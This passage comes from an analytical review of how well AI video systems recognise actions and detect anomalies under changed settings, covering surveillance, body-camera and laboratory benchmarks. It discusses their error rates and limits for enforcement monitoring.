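| ShanghaiTech | 0.380 | 0.350 | 0.498 | 0.686 |

Several scores are well below 0.5, which means that the detector tended to rate harmless frames as more unusual than anomalous ones. Rashidi attributes this to the detector having learned the background. The encoder summarises the whole picture, so an unfamiliar pavement can outweigh an unfamiliar bicycle. In the one transfer that worked, the detector used normal footage from ShanghaiTech and scored 0.714 on Ped2, slightly higher than on ShanghaiTech itself. Footage from several scenes may therefore help, although the same detector scored close to chance on Ped1 and Avenue.

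Rashidi also converted the scores into false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 90 per cent of anomalous frames, the median over all 64 pairs was 31,931 false alarms an hour. That is close to chance, since an hour holds 36,000 frames at the assumed 10 frames a second, and flagging 90 per cent of them at random would produce 32,400 flags. The figure counts frames rather than incidents, so a harmless event that stays in view for a minute can account for 600 false alarms. Merging them into one flag would not make this detector usable, because with about nine frames in ten flagged, the alarm would be on almost constantly.

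Catching 90 per cent of anomalous frames is a stricter target than a guard needs, since one flagged frame may be enough to reveal an incident. An operator could raise the detector's threshold so that it flags fewer frames. On familiar scenes, where the median was 26,406 false alarms an hour, this would remove a larger share of the false alarms than of the correct detections. On unfamiliar scenes, where the detector did no better than chance, it would on average remove the same share of both.

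The detector is deliberately simple and does not represent the best systems. It processes one still at a time, so it has no information about motion, and even on familiar scenes its average is well below other researchers' published scores. Rashidi also tried scoring frames by their distance from the overall distribution of normal frames, and on three of the datasets the ROC-AUC again fell, from 0.704 to 0.497. This suggests that the scoring rule did not cause the drop, but both versions used the same frozen encoders. A system trained end to end on video might transfer better, and Rashidi leaves that test to later work.

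Rashidi also concludes that better encoders transfer worse, because DINOv2 had the best average on familiar scenes and the largest drop on unfamiliar ones. The evidence for this is weak. All four encoders averaged between 0.490 and 0.511 on unfamiliar scenes, which is about chance level, so DINOv2 dropped the most because it started with the highest score.

The detector also received no footage from the new camera, and Rashidi suggests updating it with a short stretch of footage from that camera. That may work well on a station platform, but it would work less well for Bostrom's freedom tag. If the only footage of a workshop shows a plotter at work there, a detector updated on it will treat the plot as normal.

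### Different bodies and different kitchens

Motion sensors record no background that could mislead a model, but people move differently and carry their phones in different places. *HAROOD* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) tested wearable-sensor recognition under four kinds of change: new people, a sensor on another part of the body, data from another research project, and a different part of the same recording. It compared 16 training methods on six datasets. Most of the methods were designed to improve a model's performance on unfamiliar data. Testing them with two network designs and many settings required training 88,320 networks.

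No method was best in every test. A refined version of ordinary training ranked first of the 16 methods with one network design and fourteenth with the other. Ordinary training without the refinement did best when the sensor moved to another part of the body. Methods designed specifically for activity recognition often did worse than their original papers reported. Even using the test data to choose the settings, which no real operator could do, added only about two percentage points.

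The choice of method mattered more for some tasks than for others. On a smartphone dataset with six everyday activities, nearly every method recognised new people's movements well. On hand gestures measured through muscle signals, accuracy on parts of the recordings outside the training data ranged from 24 to 79 per cent across methods, with ordinary training at 73 per cent. Lu and colleagues give no matching scores for familiar people and positions, so their experiments show which methods cope best with a change but not how much the change reduces accuracy. An operator has to choose a method before knowing how well it will work on the new population.

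Lu and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS-120b, an open general-purpose language model that OpenAI released in 2025, by giving it raw sensor readings and asking it to name one of 12 activities. It was right about 5.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for random guessing and 65 to 67 per cent for a small network trained for the task. Language models are not well suited to reading long columns of numbers, so this result is a poor guide to what current models can do with video.

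First-person video is closer to what a freedom tag would record. Vaseqi and Clark (2026), in *Ego4OOD*, assembled 20,096 clips from cameras that people wore in Britain, India, Italy, Japan, Saudi Arabia, two parts of the United States and a Facebook Reality Labs office. They sorted the clips into nine broad categories, such as food preparation, gardening and construction. They trained each system on seven of the places and tested it on the eighth, repeating this until they had tested on every place.

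The best method averaged 55.68 per cent accuracy, against 13.47 per cent for guessing. It scored 78 per cent in Saudi Arabia but only 26 per cent in the Facebook office. A simpler network had nearly the same average, 54.02 per cent, but scored 54 per cent in Saudi Arabia and 36 per cent in the office. Two systems with similar averages can therefore fail in different places, and an agency that bought one because of its average would not know where it worked badly.

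Vaseqi and Clark calculated how far the footage from each place differed from all the rest, using only the feature vectors. The footage from India and the office differed most, and both systems were least accurate on it. Because the calculation needs no labels, an operator could use it to predict where a system is likely to do badly before relying on it. The prediction would be rough, since India's footage differed more than the office's but accuracy was lower in the office.

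The experiment has no comparison test on familiar places. It also uses features from an older video network, so newer systems may do better. On the other hand, enforcement would need far narrower categories than the experiment uses. "Food preparation" covers making a sandwich, washing vegetables and whisking eggs, and a search for dangerous work would have to distinguish between activities within such a category.

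Finer categories are harder to label consistently. On Argo1M, a larger collection of first-person clips labelled with 60 verbs, the best accuracy was only 24.92 per cent. Vaseqi and Clark found that some of the labels were close to arbitrary. For example, one clip of someone tearing a sachet was labelled "tear" and another was labelled "open". Some of the recorded errors are therefore disagreements about words. Low scores on such datasets are less serious than they look, but it is also harder to decide what a correct flag would be.

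### What better features recover

Part of the loss from a change of setting can be recovered. In *Diffusion-Based Action Recognition Generalizes to Untrained Domains*, Guimarães, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used Stable Video Diffusion, a model that learned to generate video by removing noise from corrupted clips. Removing the noise requires some representation of what the clips contain. The researchers passed clips through the frozen model, took the feature vectors from one of its middle layers, and trained a small classifier on them. They set the model to treat each clip as fairly noisy. Only coarse shapes can be recovered under heavy noise, and the features from that setting transferred better than those that captured fine detail.

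The classifier beat earlier methods on every change the group tried. After training on birds, fish, frogs and snakes, it identified the actions of other animals, including spiders and primates, 51.5 per cent of the time, compared with 42.5 per cent for the best published method. After training mostly on amateur sports clips, it recognised the same 12 actions in footage from sources such as films and television 77.6 per cent of the time, up from 60.2 per cent. Other ready-made features did much worse on that test, with one set scoring only 23.8 per cent, so whether a system transfers at all can depend on an early choice of components.

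The viewpoint test shows most directly how much a change lowers performance. It uses mean average precision, which scores out of 100 how well a system ranks clips that show an action above those that don't. On first-person video, the classifier scored 36.5 when trained on first-person video and 30.2 when trained on third-person video, about a sixth lower. The best earlier result with third-person training was 19.5. The remaining loss is fairly small, but the score is low even without a change of viewpoint.

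On film footage, a version that processed every frame as a separate picture scored 76.5 per cent, only about one point less than the full system. Most of the improvement therefore did not come from motion, and better recognition of objects, postures and settings seems to explain it. That helps to tell archery from football, but many actions differ mainly in the order of events. A picture of a man holding a box beside an open car boot, for example, could show either loading or unloading.

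*SOVABench* (Rabasseda, Nasrollahi and colleagues, 2026) tests such cases using surveillance clips of vehicles. The actions form seven pairs of opposites, including loading and unloading, entering and leaving, and opening and closing a door. For each clip, a system ranks other clips by similarity and should put those of the same action first. In telling one pair from another, such as loading or unloading from turning left or right, the best mean average precision was 38.3, compared with 3.4 for a random ranking. In telling an action from its opposite, the best score was 53.9, achieved by Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 50.3 for a random ranking.

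The result may understate how well the vision-language models recognized the actions. Each model wrote a description of each clip instead of answering a direct question about it, and a separate program compared the descriptions sentence by sentence. "He opens the door" and "he closes the door" are similar sentences, so the comparison could miss a distinction that the model had made correctly. But Rabasseda and colleagues also read the descriptions and found that many included objects that weren't there, omitted the movement or reversed its direction. Sampling seven frames a second instead of one did not help the model they tried it on.

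The wording of the request had a larger effect. Qwen3-VL's score on telling the pairs apart nearly doubled, from 14.7 to 29.1, when the researchers replaced a general request for a description with one that specified what to look for. An operator who types a vague request may therefore get much worse results than the model can produce. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL both date from 2025, and a current model might do much better if asked a direct question.

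If a system relies on appearance more than movement, its errors may also depend on who is in the picture. Băltărețu, Benschop and van Gemert (2026) examined this in *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models*, using 8,400 computer-generated clips. The clips combine 20 actions, ten versions of each, two camera distances, three backgrounds and seven skin tones. Generating the clips by computer let the researchers repeat exactly the same movement and change only the skin tone.

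The researchers tested five models trained on real video. Two scored close to chance on the generated clips, so the researchers dropped them. The other three sometimes changed their answer when only the figure's skin tone changed. In one case, a model correctly identified a cartwheel when the figure had light skin, but labeled it capoeira, an Afro-Brazilian martial art, when the figure had dark skin. The most accurate of the three models also changed its answers most often.

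This does not show a consistent bias against any group. Seven skin tones make 21 pairs, so at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, chance alone would produce about one apparent effect per model. After the researchers corrected for this, nearly all the differences between skin tones were no longer statistically significant. A model that is almost undecided between two labels may also switch after any small change, so repeating the test with shirt colour would help to show whether skin tone matters more than other changes in appearance. The generated clips may also be too unrealistic to reveal a bias that exists with real people.

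Background and camera distance had clearer effects. When the background was an autumn park, the models tended to choose a few labels, such as golf, whatever the figure was doing. A close camera cut off the limbs and made cartwheels and jogging harder to recognise, but it helped with small movements such as drinking. A system with cameras at many distances would therefore have a different error rate for each action at each camera. Operators of public cameras have also had trouble with angles.

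### Police body cameras

General models learn from so many kinds of footage that they might not need training for each new setting. Police body cameras are a hard test because the pictures shake, the light is often poor and people shout. Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (2026) describes a study in which models failed to identify basic details in one case in four, such as whether an officer had handcuffed someone or drawn a gun. These details are much better defined than "suspicious behaviour". An error rate of one in four could mean many missed guns or many false reports of guns, which would cause different problems for a monitoring system.

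*From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) distinguishes between kinds of error. The researchers collected 118 minutes of public video, 27 recordings from 16 British police forces, and called the set UKBWV-27. Human annotators marked when each of 16 types of event occurred, including handcuffing, Taser use and roadside searches. Four systems then listed the events they detected. Three used general models that accept video and sound: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni. The fourth was the researchers' own pipeline, which combines an event describer with a speech recogniser. GPT-5 sorted every system's output into the 16 types without seeing the video.

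A reported event counted as correct if it had the right label and overlapped in time with an event the annotators had marked. The overlap had to be at least 30 per cent of the whole period the two events covered. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, except in the last row.

| Recordings | Mustafa and Husain's pipeline | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Nemotron 3 Nano Omni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
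| All 27 | 63.1 | 60.6 | 52.0 | 49.7 |
| Under 2 minutes (8) | 68.3 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 53.6 |
| 2 to 5 minutes (12) | 58.9 | 50.4 | 42.1 | 40.8 |
| Over 5 minutes (7) | 53.0 | 52.1 | 40.3 | 38.4 |
| Mostly shouting or crowd noise (3) | 49.7 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 37.8 |
| Share of reported events without support | 13.6% | 14.2% | 21.7% | 29.5% |

An F1 score of 63.1 means that precision and recall cannot both be above 63.1 per cent. Even this overall figure somewhat overstates performance, because it is an average over groups of recordings, weighted by the number of recordings rather than events. Nineteen of the 27 recordings lasted more than two minutes, and the best system scored 58.9 and 53.0 on the two groups that contain them.

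The last row gives the share of reported events that could be neither seen nor heard in the recording. It looks better than the F1 scores because it ignores missed events, and because a real event reported with the wrong label or timing lowers F1 but can still count as seen or heard. An AI judge decided whether each event could be seen or heard. It agreed with people on 96 of 100 test events, but it accepted one of the 25 events that people had rejected. Because that sample is so small, the judge could wrongly accept as many as about one in five such events.

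The test was easier than police work in some ways. The recordings were public, so the general models may have seen them in training. The annotators started from events that two other AI models had proposed, so the answer key could lack events that both models missed. Most of the recordings came from news outlets and showed serious incidents. On a quiet shift, with far fewer real events to report, the same tendency to invent events would lower precision.

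It is also hard to draw fine distinctions between the systems, because each ran only once, the sample was small, and Mustafa and Husain used the recordings while designing their prompts. Gemini scored 2.5 points lower than their system but may perform no worse in practice. All four systems processed a minute of footage in under 39 seconds, so speed alone would not rule out live use.

*OmniEye* (Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed with the police in Rochester, New York, that uses a general model to search body-camera footage. The model processes the footage in 30-second windows and stores its findings in a database. When an officer asks a question, the system finds relevant windows and must run the model on them again before citing them. This second check should remove some events the model invented, but the search is unlikely to find events the model left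 out of the database.

General models seem to narrow the gap between familiar and unfamiliar settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched a pipeline built for body-camera footage, without special training on such footage or normal footage from each camera. In Rashidi's audit, by contrast, performance fell to the level of guessing, although the tasks are too different to compare scores directly. The strongest general models of late 2026 are newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro and would probably do better.

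The size of the remaining gap is hard to measure, because outsiders do not know what footage a commercial model was trained on and so cannot tell which settings its training covered. Comparing scores across conditions is more practical. Gemini scored 12.7 points lower on recordings of over five minutes than on those under two, and its lowest score was on recordings full of shouting. An agency would therefore need error rates for each condition in which it planned to use the system, and it could not assume that a good score on short, clear clips would hold for a recording of someone's whole day.

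## Experiments on rare actions the system was never taught

In the tests on new cameras and kitchens, the software had already learned the actions it had to recognise. A search for attack preparation would also have to catch actions that never appeared in the training footage. An open-set recogniser does this by checking whether an action fits any of the classes it has learned, while an anomaly detector checks whether something is unusual for the scene. Vision-language models can attempt anomaly detection without training on footage of the scene, because an operator can ask them whether anything looks abnormal.

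### Actions that fit no known class

The simplest open-set rule reuses the scores *s*ₖ that a classifier computes for the actions on its list. It treats a clip *x* as a new action unless the highest score passes a threshold α:

*x* is new if maxₖ *s*ₖ(*x*) ≤ α

Suppose a clip of a runner scores 4 for running, 1 for falling and 0 for fighting, while a clip of a man folding a deckchair scores 1, −2 and −3. With a threshold of 2, the rule accepts the first clip as running and marks the second as new. A threshold on the probabilities could not separate the two clips, because probabilities depend only on the gaps between the scores. Those gaps are the same in both clips, so the classifier gives running a probability of 94 per cent each time. Raw scores can also mislead, since a man beating a carpet might score 4 for fighting, and the rule would then accept the clip as a fight.

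*Towards Open-World Human Action Segmentation Using Graph Convolutional Networks* (Xing, Boey and Cheng, 2025) applied this rule to recordings of two-handed tasks in a kitchen and a workshop. The software was given the positions of people's joints and nearby objects, and trained on 11 of the 14 actions. Five existing networks labelled the familiar actions correctly 74 to 83 per cent of the time, but they did about as well as guessing at separating the three new actions from the familiar ones (ROC-AUC of 0.50 to 0.52).

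The group then redesigned the network and changed its training. They blended pairs of recordings to imitate in-between actions and added a penalty that drew recordings of the same action together and pushed different actions apart. The ROC-AUC rose to 0.85, although this figure comes from recordings of a single person. On a second dataset, with 37 hand actions, it was 0.73.

Doorenbos, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Modality-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Multi-Modal Action Recognition*, use a less obvious sign of novelty. Their network has one classifier for the video, one for optical flow (the pattern of motion between frames) and a joint classifier for both. On familiar actions, a weighted sum of the separate classifiers' scores predicts the joint classifier's scores almost exactly. On new actions the prediction gets worse, so the size of the error helps to identify them:

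*s*(*x*) = ‖*p̂*(*x*) − *p*(*x*)‖

Here *p*(*x*) is the joint classifier's list of probabilities and *p̂*(*x*) is the predicted list. The full method adds two more signs, which are features unlike those of the training clips and low scores for every known class. On average it beat earlier methods, but its error rates varied widely:

| Familiar actions | New actions | ROC-AUC | False-positive rate at 95% true positives |
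|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-600 (online videos) | Four other datasets, averaged | 0.89 | 39.7% |
| Part of Kinetics-600 | The rest of Kinetics-600 | 0.77 | 63.0% |
| Part of EPIC-Kitchens (first-person cooking) | The rest of EPIC-Kitchens | 0.72 | 69.0% |
| Part of UCF101 (short action clips) | The rest of UCF101 | 0.98 | 6.5% |

Researchers use the measure in the last column in two ways, and under either one the error rate for the cooking videos would be too high for continuous monitoring. If new actions count as the positives, catching 95 per cent of them means wrongly flagging 69 per cent of the familiar clips. If familiar actions count as the positives, accepting 95 per cent of them means letting 69 per cent of the new actions pass as familiar.

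The cooking test is the closest of the four to what a freedom tag would face, because the new actions happen in the same sort of room as the old ones and differ mainly in what the hands do. New clips from another dataset may also differ in lighting and filming, which makes them easier to pick out regardless of the action. In one such test, adding sound to a system that already used video and optical flow cut the false-positive rate from 12.8 to 10.8 per cent, so the tag's microphones might help a little.

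Another approach is to train on strange footage. In *What Can We Learn from Harry Potter?*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected 7,818 "atypical" clips from science-fiction trailers, cartoons, stage shows, home-video accidents, crime footage and computer-generated scenes. They used the clips to teach a classifier what unfamiliar footage looks like, then tested it on four sets of videos showing actions it had not been taught. The average ROC-AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.75. Training with random noise or diving videos gave no such benefit.

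But ordinary clips of everyday actions also raised the average ROC-AUC, to 0.73, and two of the four test sets came from the same collection as the atypical clips. On the two independent sets, the average was 0.64 without extra footage, 0.70 with ordinary clips and 0.72 with atypical ones. Most of the improvement came from adding varied footage of any kind. This is encouraging because varied footage is easy to find, but 0.72 is still far too low for a search in which nearly every new action is harmless.

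### Asking a model whether something is abnormal

Rashidi's simple anomaly detector performed at chance when the scene changed, but a vision-language model can apply general knowledge to any scene. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026) tested whether that knowledge is enough to detect anomalies. They cut two sets of surveillance footage, ShanghaiTech and the higher-resolution CHAD, into clips of one, two or three seconds. They gave each clip to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and told it to answer 1 for anomalous or 0 for normal.

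The researchers compared 13 wordings, one written by a person and 12 by chatbots. Most defined an anomaly in general terms, such as unusual, unexpected or unsafe behaviour. Each wording also had a second version that added the dataset's own list of anomaly types, such as fighting and theft. These are the results for the wording that achieved the highest F1 score on each dataset:

| Footage | Instruction | Recall | Precision | F1 |
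|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech, 3-second clips | General | 4.5% | 100% | 0.09 |
| ShanghaiTech, 3-second clips | Anomaly types named | 53.3% | 81.2% | 0.64 |
| CHAD, 2-second clips | General | 2.1% | 92.9% | 0.04 |
| CHAD, 2-second clips | Anomaly types named | 33.6% | 90.2% | 0.48 |

The clips were the same under both instructions, so the gain came from telling the model what to look for. Without a list of anomalies, it labeled almost every clip "normal". Yao and colleagues conclude that the model's vision was not the main problem. But the list came from the people who built the datasets, so it contained the same anomalies as the test, and nobody could write such a list for a kind of attack that does not exist yet.

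The rest of the instructions' wording also affected the results. On three-second ShanghaiTech clips, recall under the general instructions ranged from 0.7 to 17.8 per cent, and the best F1 was 0.29. When every instruction included the same list of types, recall still ranged from 8.9 to 53.3 per cent. The longest instructions often did worse than medium-length ones. On three-second CHAD clips, adding the list to the human-written instruction lowered recall from 7.8 to 6.7 per cent.

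The 81 per cent precision was measured on test footage in which anomalies were common. If a third of the ShanghaiTech clips were anomalous, the model would have wrongly flagged about 6 per cent of the normal ones. A camera produces 1,200 three-second clips an hour, so at that rate a guard would receive about 74 false flags an hour from each camera, before any merging of neighbouring clips.

The experiment probably understates what vision-language models can do. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from 2025, classified all the clips, while the newer models in the study only wrote instructions. The best general models of late 2026 are far more capable and would probably need less guidance. Each clip also provided only three seconds of context and counted as anomalous if even one frame was. Some misses may reflect local rules more than poor judgement, because datasets of this kind can treat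 cycling on a footpath as an anomaly, and a model can't apply that rule unless someone provides it.

Other small models have done much better with general instructions. Borodin, Kondrashov and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision*, tested six on UCF-Crime, a standard collection of surveillance videos in which 140 of the 290 test videos show a crime or accident. With two short sentences of instruction, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B found 87 per cent of the abnormal videos (its recall) with 94 per cent precision, an F1 of 0.90. Its recall fell to 30 per cent when the instruction included worked examples, and to 33 per cent when it asked for step-by-step reasoning. Across all the models and instructions, recall ranged from under 1 per cent to 98 per cent, and the model that reached 98 per cent also flagged more than half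 of the normal videos.

Much of this variation looks like a shift in the operating point. Some instructions make a model more likely to answer "abnormal" and others make it less likely, whatever it can extract from the video. In *TAU-Bench* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), six open models identified 89 to 98 per cent of anomalous videos. Recall alone cannot show whether that is good, since a model that always answered "abnormal" would score 100 per cent.

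Borodin and colleagues also trained the small models on 1,610 labelled UCF-Crime videos. One model's recall rose from 0.7 to 83 per cent with the same instruction, and the instruction's wording affected results much less. This training is a practical option for a shop or station that wants to catch known crimes, but it doesn't solve the problem for actions without examples, because the training videos showed the same kinds of event as the test.

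### Using context instead of a list

Some newer methods try to do without both the list and the training by having the model reason about the surroundings. *Context-structured Video Anomaly Detection with Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with three branches. One describes the place and what normally happens there, another tracks people and objects, and the third summarises the order of events. Each branch classifies the video separately, and in the most sensitive version the system flags a video if any branch classifies it as abnormal.

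On UCF-Crime, this raised recall to 69 per cent, from 51 per cent when the same model was asked directly, but lowered precision from 100 to 93 per cent. On UBnormal, a set of computer-generated scenes, recall rose only from 20 to 30 per cent. The underlying model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, found 87 per cent of abnormal UCF-Crime videos in tests by Borodin and colleagues, so a short, well-chosen instruction can matter more than an elaborate method.

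Earlier footage can also supply context, but it has to be relevant. In *LATERN* (Piehl and Ye, 2026), a vision-language model had a ROC-AUC of 0.864 on UCF-Crime when it judged each short segment alone. Adding a written summary of earlier segments lowered this to 0.847. The full system, which discards summaries that do not match the current picture and joins neighbouring suspicious segments into events, reached 0.876. Its visual memory holds eight segments of 16 frames each, or about four seconds at 30 frames a second. That may be long enough to show how a scuffle began, but it is far too short to connect a purchase with what someone does a week later.

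### Unusual is not the same as dangerous

Better anomaly detection would not by itself solve the enforcement problem, because most unusual behaviour is harmless. Suppose a perfect anomaly detector monitors the billion people in the earlier example, and each person does ten things a year that are new for them. The detector would correctly raise 10 billion flags a year, almost none of them relevant to enforcement.

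Tests often fail to separate unusual events from dangerous ones. *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score* (2026), for example, includes an instruction to decide whether the frames show "an anomalous, suspicious, violent, criminal, or dangerous event". A model can correctly answer yes for either a harmless oddity or a stabbing, so a guard can't tell from the answer which one occurred.

Defenders of the technology can reply that a model with broad knowledge need not use rarity as a sign of danger. It has learned from text and pictures that a fire in a shop is dangerous and a brass band is not, so an operator can ask it about danger directly. One of Kim and colleagues' videos provides some evidence for this. It shows a car park at night that suddenly becomes brighter. When asked directly, the model labelled the video abnormal. The branch that used information about the setting identified a typical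 car park with parked and moving cars, and correctly classified the video as normal.

Their results by type of event show where the reply is weaker. These are the five types with more than ten test videos:

| Event | Test videos | Found by direct question | Found using context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | 21 | 16 | 19 |
| Burglary | 13 | 3 | 10 |
| Shooting | 23 | 12 | 17 |
| Road accident | 23 | 10 | 13 |
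| Shoplifting | 21 | 4 | 9 |

The system found nearly all the explosions but fewer than half of the shoplifting incidents, which are harder to spot because the offender tries to look like a customer. It also missed ten road accidents, which are easier to see but can be brief enough to fall between the 32 frames it sampled from each video. A stronger model that examined more frames would probably find more of the shoplifting and the accidents.

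Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hazard Resemblance*, address the distinction directly. They argue that resembling a hazard does not settle whether an event is abnormal, so their system compares each hazard with harmless explanations. It has written descriptions of eight types of hazard, of a harmless look-alike for each, and of ordinary activity. For a vehicle out of control, for example, the harmless alternatives include controlled braking and parking. The system first measures how well the video matches each description and computes a margin:

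*m* = *E*(hazard) − max{*E*(ordinary activity), *E*(look-alike)}

*E* is the strength of the match, so *m* is positive only if the hazard matches better than both harmless explanations. A vision-language model then checks a two-second stretch of video, along with the two seconds before and after it. The model accepts the hazard only if the event is visible, breaks the local pattern and has no adequate harmless explanation. On three benchmarks, this method gave the best results so far among those that need no training on anomaly footage.

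This is a better design than treating everything odd as suspect, and it supports the defenders' reply for hazards that can be distinguished on camera from similar harmless activities. But somebody still had to write down the eight hazards. If a dangerous activity and its harmless counterpart look the same, the margin can't help distinguish them, however much the model has learned. The model would then need information from outside the picture to judge danger.

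Explaining a danger is also harder than detecting that something is odd. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the model Cue-R1 had the highest recall of the six, 98 per cent, but scored only 47 out of 100 for its reasoning about the risk. The best reasoning score, from a different model, was 64. All six were open models with at most 14 billion parameters, so the largest current models may reason about risk considerably better.

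Even a capable model can fail in a badly designed system. Puech, Thuau and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Binary Gating with Server-Side Vision-Language Inference for Surveillance Anomaly Classification*, used a small network to screen UCF-Crime videos before a vision-language model examined them. The small network missed 29 per cent of the abnormal videos, so the second model never received them. It also passed on about a third of the normal videos. The second model could not reject these false alarms, because its instructions stated that the footage had already been flagged as containing a crime and offered four types of incident to choose from, with no option for "normal".

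### The rare events in the test footage

The events in these benchmarks are rare in daily life but not in the test footage. Nearly half of the UCF-Crime test videos and three-quarters of those in UBnormal are abnormal. Kim and colleagues' system wrongly flagged about 7 of the 150 normal UCF-Crime videos. If only one video in a thousand were abnormal, its precision would fall from 93 to about 1.5 per cent at the same recall and false-positive rate.

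Most of the events are also incidents already in progress. UCF-Crime covers abuse, arrests, arson, assault, burglary, explosions, fights, road accidents, robbery, shootings, shoplifting, stealing and vandalism. An arrest counts as an anomaly even though the police may be acting properly. The pedestrian datasets include bicycles and carts on walkways, and other collections include falls. These are sensible tests for a system meant to detect a fight or a fall within seconds, which could bring help sooner.

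Covert preparation differs from nearly all of these events because someone preparing an attack may never do anything on camera that is unlawful or even odd. The videos in the collection by Yang and colleagues last 27 seconds on average, and those in the UCF-Crime test set about two minutes, so most of the evidence a model needs is in one short recording. The harm, or the act that causes it, is usually in view. Shoplifting comes closest to preparation because the thief is trying to pass unnoticed, but a well-placed camera can still record the thief putting the goods into a bag.

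## Experiments on laboratory work and activity spread over days

Unlike a shop theft, which takes seconds, preparation for an attack may consist of ordinary technical steps spread over weeks. To detect it, software would have to identify each step, track the steps as one procedure and infer its purpose. Researchers have tested the first two abilities, and part of the third, on videos of routine laboratory work. They wanted to help scientists record and repeat experiments, so the videos show people doing harmless work in full view of the camera.

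### From single steps to whole procedures

Software can name the steps of a procedure very well when it has been trained on that procedure. For *FineBio*, Yagi, Ohashi and colleagues (2024) filmed 32 volunteers following seven standard molecular-biology protocols, for 14.5 hours in total. They trained two networks on some of the volunteers and tested them on others. The better network correctly labelled 90.2 per cent of the video frames, choosing from a list of 32 steps.

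The conditions were favourable for recognition. Everyone used the same set of equipment on a black table, and the steps of each protocol always came in the same order. If a volunteer did them in the wrong order, the researchers filmed the trial again. A network could therefore infer the current step from the ones before and after it, but it could not do this for a procedure that was not in its training data.

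Accuracy was lower for individual hand movements within a step. These movements lasted 0.9 seconds on average. To get one right, a third network had to identify the movement, the object in the hand and any other object affected. Its mean average precision was 34.1 out of 100, compared with 60.0 for the movement alone. Tubes and pipettes are small, look alike and often sit inside other equipment. The networks are several years old, and a current model might do much better.

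The step-naming network confused two steps in which the volunteer moved liquid from one tube to another. The liquids were different but the movements were nearly the same, so any model would have difficulty telling the steps apart. If both liquids are clear, only a label or an earlier step distinguishes them. *ProBio*, a dataset for studying intelligent monitoring in biology laboratories, has a separate test for tracking transparent liquids. The dataset contains 180.6 hours of video of 13 common experiments, and the project's website, *ProBio Dataset*, reports that models recognised actions much less well than people did.

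General vision-language models don't need training on each protocol. In *ExpVid*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 of them with 7,800 questions about 390 videos from a journal that publishes filmed experiments. The questions covered single steps, stages of a procedure, and the conclusions of the whole study. Fifteen undergraduates with no biomedical training answered the first two kinds for comparison. In *SciVideoBench*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 harder questions, each with ten possible answers, about 241 videos from the same journal. Some were about the scientific reason for a step, others were about what would have happened if the researcher had done it differently, and the rest required a calculation from quantities in the video.

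| Ability | Task | Researchers | Best model's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a step | Tools, materials, quantities and operations in clips of about 8 seconds | Xu and colleagues | 60.2 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 37.6 (untrained students) |
| Following a procedure | Four tasks on stages of about 48 seconds | Xu and colleagues | 57.5 (GPT-5) | 42.1 (untrained students) |
| Following a procedure | One of those four tasks: finding the missing step | Xu and colleagues | 27.2 (GLM-4.5V) | 45.6 (untrained students) |
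| Inferring a scientific purpose | Findings and significance of a whole experiment | Xu and colleagues | 56.4 (GPT-5) | None |
| Inferring a scientific purpose | Reasons, consequences and calculations | Deng and colleagues | 64.3 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 17.4 (graduate students) |

The best models beat the students on most tasks, but the students were a weak standard. On questions about tools and materials, the students scored below 18 per cent, while guessing among the four options would give 25 per cent. The missing-step task is more informative because the students did far better on it than any model. The researchers cut one step out of a clip, supplied the list of steps, and asked which one the clip did not show. A monitoring system would face a similar problem whenever part of the work happened out of view.

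Letting a model reason at length before answering did not reliably help. Sometimes the answers got worse because the model worked out the most logical way to do the experiment and lost track of what the video showed. A system that does this might fill in the usual steps of a familiar procedure and miss a departure from them. *EgoErrorVQA* (2026) tested models on such departures, using first-person videos of people making mistakes while following instructions. Human viewers identified the mistakes with higher precision and F1 scores than any model.

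Models can also answer some questions from scientific knowledge instead of the video. When Xu and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to put steps in order, it scored 86.0 per cent with the video and 79.6 per cent without it. Newer models have more of this knowledge. *Video-Index* (2026) describes tests in which Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 received only the questions and possible answers. Accuracy was 52.1 per cent on the ExpVid questions and 54.0 per cent on those from SciVideoBench. Adding a single frame raised accuracy to 64.5 per cent on ExpVid but did not raise it on SciVideoBench.

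When Deng and colleagues tested models without the video, none scored above 19 per cent, so the questions originally seemed to require watching it. Newer models may have been trained on the published papers that accompany the videos, or they may be better at ruling out wrong answers. Either way, a high score on these questions is now weak evidence that a model can work out a person's purpose from what they are doing.

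The questions about purpose in these tests are also purely scientific, such as why a step is necessary or what an experiment showed. None is about what the person at the bench intends to do with the result. The tests therefore give a good measure of how well models name steps in known protocols, and a partial measure of how well they follow a procedure, over stages of less than a minute. They do not measure how well models infer a person's intention, the ability that matters most for enforcement.

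### Following one person for a week

The laboratory videos last minutes, so they do not show whether a model can connect what a person did on Monday with what they did on Friday. The recordings in *EgoLife* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) are long enough to test this. Six volunteers lived in one house for a week and prepared an Earth Day party while wearing camera glasses for about eight hours a day. The researchers wrote 3,000 multiple-choice questions, two-thirds of which needed evidence from more than two hours earlier. Some were about habits, and others were about where an object was or who had used it last.

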